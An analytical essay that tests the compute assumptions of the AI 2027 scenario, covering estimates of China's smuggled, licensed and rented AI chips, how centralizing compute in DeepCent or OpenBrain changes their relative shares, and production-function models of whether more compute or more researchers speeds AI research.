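Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways. The first starts with the roughly 280,000 H100e of chips that indictments and news investigations describe as missing or diverted in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI lowers this figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected cases, which gives about 530,000 H100e. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market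 by the volume each probably handles, which gives about 700,000 H100e.

Epoch AI combines the two and gets a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's compute. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's own AI compute.

Two cases account for most of the alleged diversion. US prosecutors have accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, or about 140,000 H100e, through a front company. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, but the indictment specifically traces only $510 million worth there. In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Reporters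 have not shown that the missing 50,000 reached China.

Trade data suggests a similar scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In most cases where Epoch AI gives a manufacturer's price, it is about $15,000 to $25,000 per H100e. At those prices, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 130,000 to 210,000 H100e. At the price of around $50,000 that some buyers in China paid, it would buy only about 64,000. These totals could include chips from the known cases, so adding them to the other estimates might double-count some.

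The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80%, an eightfold range that can outweigh every other assumption. The Supermicro case alone led ChinaTalk to raise its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

The scenario's figure for smuggling, 450,000 H100e entering China illegally in the year to mid-2026, is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 480,000 for calendar 2025. If China keeps smuggling the same amount each year, smuggling will matter less and less. Half a million H100e was nearly 4% of what the world added in 2025, but would be only about 1.5% of what it is on course to add in 2026.

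### Licensed sales

The chips sold legally to China were designed to fit the export rules of the time. After the October 2022 controls, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but nearly the same processing power as its standard models. The United States restricted both a year later. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had about 15% of an H100's processing power but a lot of fast memory. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, according to ChinaTalk. That is 224,000 H100e, but this unit understates what China gained because an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models.

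In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, the United States began requiring a license to export the H20 to China, which halted sales. It reversed course in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip. Tao reports that new Chinese guidelines also required data centers with government support to use only domestic chips and to replace foreign ones in projects already under way.

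The American government went further on December 8, 2025, when it announced that it would approve H200 sales. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100, so a million of them would have nearly doubled the compute that Chinese companies legally owned. *Geopolitics & The Chip Wars*, an anonymous online guide, says that under the rule that followed in January 2026, officials would review each application, take 25% of the revenue and cap sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States. Exporters also had to show that the sales would not reduce supply to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

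Few if any chips seem to have shipped under these terms by the spring. Tom's Hardware describes a deadlock in which American regulators required Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-center market and assumed no revenue from it. Epoch AI's customs estimate of about 10%, published in October 2026, does not suggest a large inflow after that.

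*AI 2027* overestimated China's legal chip imports, forecasting about a million weaker chips such as the H20, or 250,000 H100e in total, in the year to mid-2026. It treated American enforcement as the main limit on China's access to Nvidia chips, and did not foresee that Washington would offer a much better chip or that Beijing would turn chips away.

### Chips rented abroad

Renting may be China's largest single source of compute. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is 37,500 H100e. Such deals were generally legal until the rule of November 2026, and Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia on five- to seven-year contracts.

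ChinaTalk's median of 1.03 million H100e rests mainly on projects in that region, especially a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that Oracle built and the Chinese company ByteDance uses. The median also includes an allowance for undiscovered deals. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026), Cassia King estimates that American clouds alone could add over 60% to China's compute.

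These numbers support Dean's guess that Southeast Asian data centers gave Chinese users an extra 4.5% of the world total in 2024. ChinaTalk puts rented chips at 5% of the total at the end of 2025.

People disagree about whether chips rented abroad are as useful as chips in China. According to ChinaTalk, the delay in sending data between China and overseas data centers probably rules out large-scale training. A reader replied that delay should not prevent training, and that China's restrictions on exporting user data were a more likely obstacle. The reader seems to be right about delay, since the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. A model can be trained entirely within one foreign data center, and only the finished weights need to be transferred.

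### What a 12% share would now require

Together, these estimates give a rough projection for the end of 2026. China had about 1.8 million H100e at home at the end of 2025. Huawei should add 0.9 million, other Chinese designers perhaps 0.2 million, and smugglers 0.5 million if they bring in as many as in 2025. That makes 3.4 million, or between 6% and 7% of the 52 million sold worldwide. To use 12% of the total, Chinese companies would also have to rent 2.8 million H100e abroad, 2.7 times as much as they were renting at the end of 2025. This is possible, because the world's compute has been growing about that fast, but rented chips would then make up almost half of the compute China uses.

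Dean's estimate for the end of 2027 is harder to reach, with China using 12–13 million of the world's 100 million H100e. Another year of similar domestic production and smuggling would bring the total inside China to only about 5 million. China would have to get at least 7 million more through renting, licensed purchases or much more smuggling.

Dean and the AI Futures Project assumed that American enforcement would stay weak. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers targets rented compute, the source that would have to grow most for China to reach Dean's estimate. If China's rented compute stopped growing at 2.8 million H100e and legal imports did not resume, China would use about 8% of Dean's projected world total at the end of 2027 instead of 12%.

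## How centralization turns a national share into one project's share

The United States has about five times as much compute as China, but in *AI 2027* OpenBrain has only about twice as much as DeepCent, because China merges its AI developers while the United States leaves its own to compete.

### The arithmetic of pooling

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes that many companies and uses compete for chips in both countries. It puts Google at about 15% of the world's advanced compute (not all of it used for AI), OpenAI at 5–10%, and DeepSeek at barely 1%. In the scenario, China then commits 10% of the world's compute, out of its 15% share, to one national project, while the leading American company reaches 15–20% through ordinary commercial growth. That company therefore has 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project.

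The gap between the leading projects equals the national gap times the American leader's share of US compute, divided by the Chinese leader's share of Chinese compute. If OpenBrain has 20 of America's 75 points (27%) and DeepCent has 10 of China's 15 (67%), the national gap is 5 and the project gap is 5 × 0.27 ÷ 0.67, or about 2. The table shows how the project gap changes when either country concentrates more or less of its compute in one project.

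| Chinese leader's share of world compute | American leader has 15% | American leader has 20% | American leader has 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (DeepSeek, before any pooling) | 15 | 20 | 50 |
| 5% (a third of China's compute) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 10% (two thirds) | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 15% (all of it) | 1 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

Doubling the fraction of its compute that China pools has the same effect as doubling its chips, but the fraction is much harder to predict. The top of ChinaTalk's 90% range for China's total compute is 2.7 times the bottom, while complete pooling would give one project 15 times DeepSeek's 1%.

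The AI Futures Project calls its assumptions conservative because they have China centralize almost all of its compute within about a year, while the United States hardly centralizes at all. Slower or less complete pooling in China would widen the American lead. But the estimate gives the Chinese project only 10 points of China's 15% share, or two thirds. If China pooled almost all of its compute, an American leader with 15% would have almost no lead, so a 1.5-to-1 ratio is not the worst case for the United States.

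### The Tianwan site and the DeepCent collective

The pooling begins in mid-2026, when China's leader orders the nationalization of AI research. Companies have to share information immediately, and over the next year the best researchers join a DeepCent-led collective that shares algorithms, data and chips. The government also creates a Centralized Development Zone around the Tianwan data center, with secure housing and offices. The collective soon uses almost 50% of China's compute, and over 80% of new chips go to Tianwan.

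These percentages measure different things. The collective can use any chip in China whose owner has to share it, so it always has at least as much compute as the site.

| Date in the story | China's compute (H100e) | At Tianwan | Working for the collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 3 million | Construction under way | Almost 50% |
| February 2027 | about 5.6 million | 40% | Not stated |
| August 2027 | about 8.3 million | 60% | Almost all |
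| December 2027 | 12–13 million | about 70% | Not stated |

(The February total applies a 12% share to an interpolation of Dean's world totals.)

China can fill the site without moving many old chips because its stock is growing fast. It adds about 2.6 million H100e between mid-2026 and February 2027. If 80% of these go to Tianwan, the site has 2.1 million, or 37% of the national total, close to the scenario's 40%. To have 5 million H100e at Tianwan by August, China would have to send about 94% of all the chips added since mid-2026 there, or move some older ones.

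The main purpose of the site is security. By February 2027 China has disconnected it from outside networks and separated its teams from one another. The American president orders cyberattacks in retaliation for the theft of Agent-2, but they do no serious immediate damage. In August the only Chinese chips outside the collective are at sites without this protection. But concentration gives the Pentagon, which is drawing up plans to strike Chinese data centers, one very large target.

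Pooling Chinese compute in one project does little to narrow the gap with the leading American company. In mid-2026 the collective has about half of China's 12%, or 6% of world compute. Dean gives the leading American company an average of 14% between April 2026 and March 2027, a little over twice the collective's share. By August 2027 DeepCent has 10% and OpenBrain has 20%, which is still twice as much. DeepCent has to absorb nearly every other Chinese developer just to keep up with OpenBrain's growth.

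### What the United States could pool

In August 2027 the White House makes a plan in case China threatens America's lead. It would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense, to take data centers from OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, and so from two to five times DeepCent's, without adding any chips to the American total. The White House doesn't carry out the plan until the slowdown ending.

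OpenBrain would then have 50 of America's 70 points, a slightly larger share than the two thirds of its compute that China pools in *Why America Wins*. In Dean's projection for the end of 2027, OpenAI, standing in for the leading company, has 20%, Google's AGI effort 16%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta's AGI effort 6%. To raise the leader's 20% to 50%, the government would have to take two thirds of the compute the four rivals use.

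At the end of 2025, a centralized project would have had less compute to take over. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the same five developers. The table compares these with the compute China could have pooled, according to ChinaTalk's count.

| Project, end of 2025 | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
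| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million |
| Hypothetical: all chips inside China | 1.8 million |
| Hypothetical: two thirds of them | 1.2 million |

The five American developers together had 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. To give one project 50%, the government would also have had to take chips from ordinary cloud customers.

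A merged Chinese project with every chip in the country would have had about as much compute as OpenAI. The comparison overstates China's position, because ChinaTalk counts chips sold, including some still in transit, while Epoch AI counts capacity that developers can use. Even so, the AI Futures Project was right that pooling could nearly offset a large national gap. Without pooling, China had no developer near the top. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) names five American companies as having the most compute, though it has not yet estimated what the leading Chinese labs have.

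OpenBrain's 20% also looks plausible. OpenAI had about 11% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold that year while the world's tripled. If its share kept growing by a third each year, it would reach about 19% by the end of 2027. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 is also close to the 10 gigawatts that Dean expects the leading company to use.

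American companies can also concentrate compute without a law. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has a sixth as much compute as there was inside China at the end of 2025. Google could concentrate even more on its own. It owned about 5 million H100e, nearly three times the total in China, and Epoch AI thinks DeepMind used less than half of it. If Google gave DeepMind most of the rest, the leading Chinese project would be far behind even if China pooled all its compute.

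### Would China's chips work as one pool?

Adding up H100e assumes that one project could use all the chips together, but China's chips are unusually varied. The largest group of identical chips in ChinaTalk's count is 650,000 Huawei 910Cs, worth about 500,000 H100e, or 28% of the compute inside the country. The rest includes 600,000 older Huawei 910Bs, 1.5 million H20s, several other Nvidia models, and chips from at least nine other Chinese designers. Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, so their owners have to find someone else to repair them.

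Newer chips are adding to the variety. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* describes new accelerators from Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu, all of which also develop AI models. If the three merged, at least two might have to give up their own chip line or keep maintaining separate software for it. The merged project would also have to support Nvidia's H200 if it used that chip, which Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) reports as shipping from August.

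Software can hide some of these differences. More than ten Chinese chipmakers had SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B model working on their hardware the day it was released in November 2026, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026). But this only means that each type of chip can run a finished model. Training one large model across several types at once is much harder, because the slowest chips can hold up the others.

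A pooled project wouldn't necessarily have to do that, because it could train on its best chips and use the rest to generate data, run experiments and serve customers. Anthropic already works with Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips, and its main Amazon site alone has about 500,000 H100e of one type. OpenBrain would also have to deal with mixed hardware if it took over Google's data centers, where most of the compute comes from Google's own chips. Some evidence also suggests that Chinese chips are good enough for training, despite DeepSeek's failure with them. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, purportedly trained only on Huawei chips, topped the rankings of open-weight models within a week of its release in June. Mixed hardware would probably make a Chinese pool less efficient, but pooling would still have some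 value.

Distance matters for similar reasons. OpenBrain uses five huge data centers in March 2027, three to generate training data and two to update the model. Tao reports that more than 30 Chinese cities are developing AI computing centers, but many sites in western China still mostly do general-purpose computing and storage. Fast links could help connect the better sites. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post from the data-center vendor Introl, describes a network meant to make distant sites perform almost like one by using dedicated fiber and guaranteed transmission times. The network still relies on scheduling software that minimizes traffic between sites, so it would suit independent experiments better than one enormous training run.

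Rented chips are a bigger problem because China can't move them to Tianwan or protect them from American rules. They made up 37% of the 2.8 million H100e that China used at the end of 2025. If the scenario's 15% includes rented chips, as Dean's 14% does, then the scenario's two-thirds pooling would have required about 1.9 million H100e. That is slightly more than all the chips inside China, so the project would have needed some abroad as well.

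### Customers, rivals and construction

Pooling would also take chips away from people who already use them. Corvino, writing for ChinaTalk, estimates that serving users in China takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running nonstop. Businesses that build AI models into their own software account for about 50,000 of these and recommendation algorithms for 30,000. Surveillance, military-related and industrial systems take perhaps 45,000, the figure Corvino is least confident in. Allowing for quiet hours and spare capacity, this work needs about 431,000 installed H100-equivalents, or 15% of China's total.

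By this estimate, Dean's assumption that China could devote 90% of its compute to AGI is only a little too high. But many of the remaining chips may not be ready to use. Corvino assumes that only 20% of the fleet is working at any moment, because so many chips are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Demand from existing services is also growing quickly. If it grew fivefold in 2026, roughly as fast as global use of AI models has been growing, those services would need about 2.2 million H100e by the end of the year, well over half of the 3.4 million that China is on course to have at home by then. The government would then have to choose between its AGI project and a large part of the economy's use of AI.

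The companies have their own reasons to resist centralization. Rhodium Group surveyed 13 listed firms and expects Chinese spending on AI infrastructure to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), or 15–20% of the American level. The firms raise much of their outside money from shareholders and banks, who may object if the government hands the resulting data centers to a competitor. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin 2026) describes this domestic competition as "brutal". The government has forced reluctant companies to comply before, and in the scenario it does so again. But a company that expects to lose its chips has less reason to keep buying them, so announcing a merger could slow the growth of the combined chip supply.

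Provinces compete too. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly offer electricity subsidies of up to 50% to large data centers that use domestic chips, according to Tao. If over 80% of new chips went to Tianwan, on the east coast, most of the data centers these provinces are subsidizing would get very few.

Building a centralized site also takes time. In the story, Tianwan has enough power in mid-2026 for what would be the world's largest cluster, and it holds 5 million H100e by August 2027. That much compute would need 2.75 gigawatts at the 550 watts per H100e that Dean projects for 2027, and China's less efficient chips could raise the requirement above 5 gigawatts.

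The nearest real counterpart is Z.ai's 1-gigawatt data center. OpenAI fits about 900,000 H100e into each gigawatt, so a gigawatt of Chinese chips with half the efficiency might provide 450,000. That is about half of what Huawei is expected to make in 2026, so Z.ai may have had to open the site with much of its capacity unused. China can probably supply the electricity for a site like Tianwan, but not the chips. Even if it put every chip in the country there at the end of 2026, the site would have 3.4 million H100e, short of the 5 million it has in the story eight months later.

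### What China had pooled by late 2026

The Chinese government took steps in 2026 to connect the country's data centers. In March its annual work report called for "ultra-large" computing clusters and better national monitoring of computing resources, according to Global Neighbours' *China's AI boom is rewiring its power grid*. In May four government bodies issued a joint plan to give AI a secure supply of energy by 2027. In June *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials were drafting a five-year, 2 trillion yuan program to link scattered computing facilities into one grid by 2028. The state-owned companies China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of it.

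Part of the network already exists. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) describes a national platform, meant to "centrally pool" computing resources, that is connecting local platforms in 31 provincial-level regions. The platform works as a marketplace, with more than 200 suppliers and 10,000 business users, and offers over 300 large models. The description resembles the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, but the platform helps more users find chips to rent rather than taking chips away from them, as DeepCent's collective does.

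The government also influences what companies buy, but mainly their choice of supplier. The draft program would require at least 80% of core technology, including AI chips, to come from Chinese suppliers. The story uses a similar percentage for where new chips go. Real chips seem to be clustering geographically, though for commercial reasons. Twenty of China's 30 leading private computing companies have set up in Inner Mongolia for its cheap wind and solar power and cool climate, but they remain separate companies.

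The planned spending also doesn't suggest that China is backing a single national champion. The 2 trillion yuan program would spend about $59 billion a year. Rhodium Group expects the companies it surveyed, including the state telecoms, to spend more than twice that in 2026. It thinks even a more aggressive state investment drive would probably focus on chips rather than the leading AI labs. DeepSeek, the company DeepCent most resembles in name, is still short of resources. In November, *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quoted its founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." By that month in the scenario, DeepCent leads a collective with around half of the country's compute.

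In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) uses the terms "infrastructural statecraft" and "managed pluralism", which both fit this record better than "nationalization". The government builds and regulates shared infrastructure, and many companies compete to use it. A secret project could exist alongside them, but one with half of China's compute would be hard to hide from the companies that had lost their chips to it. It is also disputed whether China's leaders want such a project at all.

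Chinese officials could still change course, and the new national monitoring network would help by showing them where the chips are. In the story, pooling is almost complete about 14 months after the order to nationalize. If the order came in December 2026, pooling at DeepCent would be almost complete in early 2028. At recent rates of production and smuggling, China would have about 5 million H100e at home by then, or 5% of the world total that Dean projects for the end of 2027. If OpenBrain had 20%, it would have four times as much compute as DeepCent.

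## How a compute lead becomes a research-speed lead

A project's research speed depends on its compute, how good its AI researchers are, and whether it has more ideas than it has compute to test, so a project with twice its rival's compute does not necessarily advance twice as fast. *AI 2027* measures AI's contribution to research speed with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which in August 2027 is 25 for OpenBrain and 10 for DeepCent.

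### What the multiplier counts

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the multiplier by comparing two hypothetical versions of the leading project. One uses AI freely in its research. The other cannot use AI built after 2024 to speed up its work on algorithms, though it can still experiment on AI models or generate training data with them. If the second version needs N weeks to make the algorithmic progress that the first makes in one, the multiplier is N. The comparison counts all elapsed time, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

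The multiplier covers only algorithms, meaning better ways of turning compute into capability. The AI Futures Project attributes about half of normal AI progress to algorithms and the other half to growth in compute, which continues at its usual speed. In June 2027 OpenBrain's multiplier is 10, so its overall rate of progress is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times normal, given as "about 5x" in the scenario.

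The multiplier is also relative to what people would have achieved at the same stage. If ordinary research halves the cost of training a model like GPT-4 every year, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before research reached its limits.

According to an appendix to the forecast, every company's multiplier uses the same no-AI baseline, which is OpenBrain's projected staff and compute. DeepCent's multiplier of 10 is therefore the speed-up its AI would give a project with OpenBrain's staff and compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose a fixed baseline because a company could otherwise raise its multiplier by firing its human researchers, without improving its AI. On a strict reading, the gap between 25 and 10 reflects the difference between two AI systems and leaves out the difference in chips.

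### Researchers and experiments

Once AI does most of the research, a project can use extra compute in two ways: to run more or faster AI researchers, or to run more experiments. Dean expects the leading company to spend far more on experiments:

| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | July–September 2027 | October–December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research experiments | 4% | 28% | 35% |
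| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| Training runs | 40% | 22% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% | 22% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 18% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The share of compute used to run AI researchers stops at 6% because a larger share would produce more ideas but leave fewer chips to test them. Even 6% is enough to run a very large workforce. In March 2027, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times, yet OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI.

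A company can also run fewer copies of a model so that each one runs faster. Dean calculates that specialized chips with the computing power of about 100,000 H100e could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens (word fragments) a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The slower copies would together produce about 15 times as much text.

Experiments may already have taken a much larger share in 2024 than Dean assumes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of released models. It reports similar ratios for Chinese companies. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since Epoch AI counts any training that did not lead directly to a public product as an experiment. But if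 experiments already take such a large share, companies can gain less research speed by moving chips from other uses and must rely more on getting new chips.

The other route has grown quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, below the 3–4% of all compute that Dean forecast for 2025 and 2026.

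### What doubling compute does

Economists describe the relationship between inputs and output with a production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard one for AI research:

F = (γEˢ + (1 − γ)Lˢ)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, E is experiment compute, L is research labor (human and AI together), and γ is the weight on compute. The speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to F^λ, where λ is at most 1 and is lower if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work.

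The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, researchers who are short of chips can largely make up for it by thinking harder, for example by designing smaller experiments or choosing better ones. If it is below 1, ideas eventually need testing at scale, and extra thinking achieves little without more chips. If it is 1, the formula becomes E^γ × L^(1−γ), and doubling one input raises effort by a percentage that is fixed for that input, regardless of how much of either input there already is.

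The table shows how research effort changes when γ is one half and both inputs start at 1.

| Change in inputs | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the experiments and twice the labor | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Twice the experiments only | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Four times the labor only | 1.6 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 times the labor only | 2 | 32 | 266 |

If AI does all the research, a side with twice the compute can run twice as many experiments and twice as many copies of the same AI. This doubles its research effort whatever the value of σ, but the gain in speed depends on λ. If λ is 0.5, that side is only 1.4 times as fast. Substitutability (σ) matters much more when a better model multiplies the labor while the number of chips stays fixed.

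Kokotajlo and Lifland don't use this formula, but their estimates imply something similar. They guess that frontier AI researchers with a tenth of their compute would work at 40% of their current speed. This makes speed proportional to experiment compute to the power 0.4, so doubling that compute multiplies speed by about 1.32. They also guess that 30 times as many researchers working in parallel would triple progress. This gives an exponent of 0.32, so doubling the number of AI copies multiplies progress by 1.25. Together, these factors imply that a project with twice the compute and the same AI would make algorithmic progress about 1.65 times as fast. With 1.5 times the compute, progress would be about 1.35 times as fast.

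The evidence behind these exponents is thin. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because frontier research needs more compute than safety research. The same poll suggested that ten times more compute would speed people up by only 18%, while the median answer of 185 people in a Twitter poll was between 20% and 100%. These answers suggest that human researchers in 2025 were limited more by time than by chips. Extra chips should matter more once AI makes labor abundant, so the exponent of 0.4 may be a better guide to 2027 than to the present.

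### OpenBrain and DeepCent in August 2027

In August 2027, DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and progresses half as fast. The AI Futures Project attributes the slower pace mainly to the compute deficit.

The multipliers roughly fit the claim about pace. DeepCent's algorithmic progress is 40% as fast as OpenBrain's (10 ÷ 25). Half of normal progress comes from growing compute. With that included, DeepCent's overall progress is 5.5 times the normal rate and OpenBrain's is 13 times, a ratio of 42%.

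The claim about the cause depends on what the multipliers include. If they measure each project's actual speed on its own chips, the 2.5-fold gap between them reflects both more compute and a better model. Twice the compute accounts for a factor of 1.65, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for the model. If they follow the strict definition, the better model accounts for the entire 2.5-fold gap, and having fewer chips slows DeepCent further.

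| | Multipliers include each side's chips | Multipliers compare only the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of OpenBrain's better model | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Effect of twice the compute | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Gap in algorithmic progress | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| DeepCent's total pace, relative to OpenBrain's | 42% | 27% |

The first reading fits "half the pace", and compute then explains slightly more than half of the gap. The second is closer to the scenario's wording, in which DeepCent's AIs "give a 10x research progress multiplier", but it implies that DeepCent moves at about a quarter of OpenBrain's pace. The AI Futures Project probably used its multipliers more loosely in the story than in the supplement. Even on the first reading, "mainly" is only just right. It would be wrong if extra copies of the AI added nothing, because compute would then account for a factor of 1.32 and the model for 1.9.

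Compute also affects research speed indirectly, because a project's past chips helped to produce its present model. DeepCent's multiplier in August is 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June. Its 8.3 million H100e are also close to the 9 million that Dean expects the leading company to use on average between April and June. Both figures roughly match DeepCent's two-month lag behind OpenBrain.

This also explains how DeepCent can move at half the leader's pace without falling further behind in time. While progress is accelerating, a follower that repeats the leader's path two months later is always moving more slowly than the leader, so the gap in capability grows even though the lag stays at two months.

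### Could more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Some readers of *AI 2027* objected that China's supply of talented people could compensate for its lack of chips. China has about four times America's population and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. The AI Futures Project doubts that this gives China an advantage, since the United States recruits from all over the world, but supposes for the sake of argument that China has two to four times as much talent. It argues that such an advantage "barely even registers" in comparison with near-superintelligent AI, which would multiply the talent pool by 1,000, with every worker as good as the best human, and still speed up progress only 25 times.

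The 25 comes from a chain of guesses in *Takeoff Forecast*:

| Step | Effect on algorithmic progress |
|---|---|
| Make every researcher 30 times faster | 7x |
| Add 30 times as many researchers | 3x |
| Make them all as good as the best | 2.5x |
| Allow for copies sharing the same blind spots | 0.25–0.95x |
| Combined median | 26x |

The first step is well below 30 because each researcher has only a thirtieth as much compute per unit of working time. (By the forecast's formula, this reduces speed to 26% of what it would otherwise be, not the reported 22%, so the first step should be nearly 8.) Kokotajlo and Lifland got a similar result, 24, by adjusting the answers of five current or former employees of frontier AI companies. A third method, which multiplied the gains from each way AI could improve research, gave 417, and they set it aside as too high.

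Even if the figure of 25 is correct, the conclusion about China needs a further assumption. If every doubling of talent had the same effect, speed would rise with talent to the power of ln 25 ÷ ln 1,000, or 0.47. Twice the talent would then make research 1.4 times as fast. Four times the talent would make it 1.9 times as fast, which is more than the factor of 1.65 that OpenBrain gains from having twice DeepCent's compute. The second step most resembles hiring more people, and with its exponent of 0.32, four times the talent would still make research 1.6 times as fast.

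The effect need not be the same for every doubling. The production function shows how much this matters. Suppose λ is 1 and γ is always set so that 1,000 times the labor gives 25 times the progress:

| Elasticity of substitution | 4 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (labor replaces experiments poorly) | 3.6x | 25x |
| 1 | 1.9x | 25x |
| 2 (labor replaces experiments well) | 1.3x | 25x |

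Under a hard compute bottleneck, as in the first row, the early additions of labor are the most valuable because chips are not yet scarce. The argument therefore works only if returns to talent are low from the start, not just low on average over a thousandfold increase. If a shortage of chips already held back human researchers that severely, and labor was a poor substitute for chips, 1,000 times the labor could not produce a 25-fold speed-up.

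Company budgets give the argument some support. The AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labor. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company minimizes its costs, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by a percentage equal to that input's share of spending. If labor is one seventh of spending, quadrupling it multiplies research effort by 4^(1/7), or about 1.2. But the calculation should use labor's share of research spending, and much of OpenAI's compute serves customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which would give a factor of 1.6. The rule holds only for small changes, so both results are less reliable for a fourfold increase.

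The quality of researchers may matter more than their number. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who were working or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go, with the same compute, if everyone was as good as their company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. If a larger talent pool gave China better people at the top, the effect on its research speed could be much larger than any of these exponents imply.

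The argument is strongest late in the story, when AI supplies almost all the labor. Having four times as many human researchers would then add little to the work of hundreds of thousands of AI copies, and the number of copies depends on chips. Human researchers still matter earlier in the story. Removing them from OpenBrain in June 2027 would halve its research speed, and a talent advantage in 2025 or 2026 could help China build its first automated researcher sooner.

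### Does compute hold research back?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If companies responded by using a lot more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes.

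The first estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggests that labor can easily replace experiment compute. But a realistic experiment needed far more compute in 2024 than in 2014, because frontier models had grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate that counts experiments near the scale of the latest models. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, even though each operation had become cheaper, and the second estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

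The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The level of this ratio doesn't affect either estimate, but changes in it could. The second estimate is especially sensitive to such changes because a constant ratio means the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

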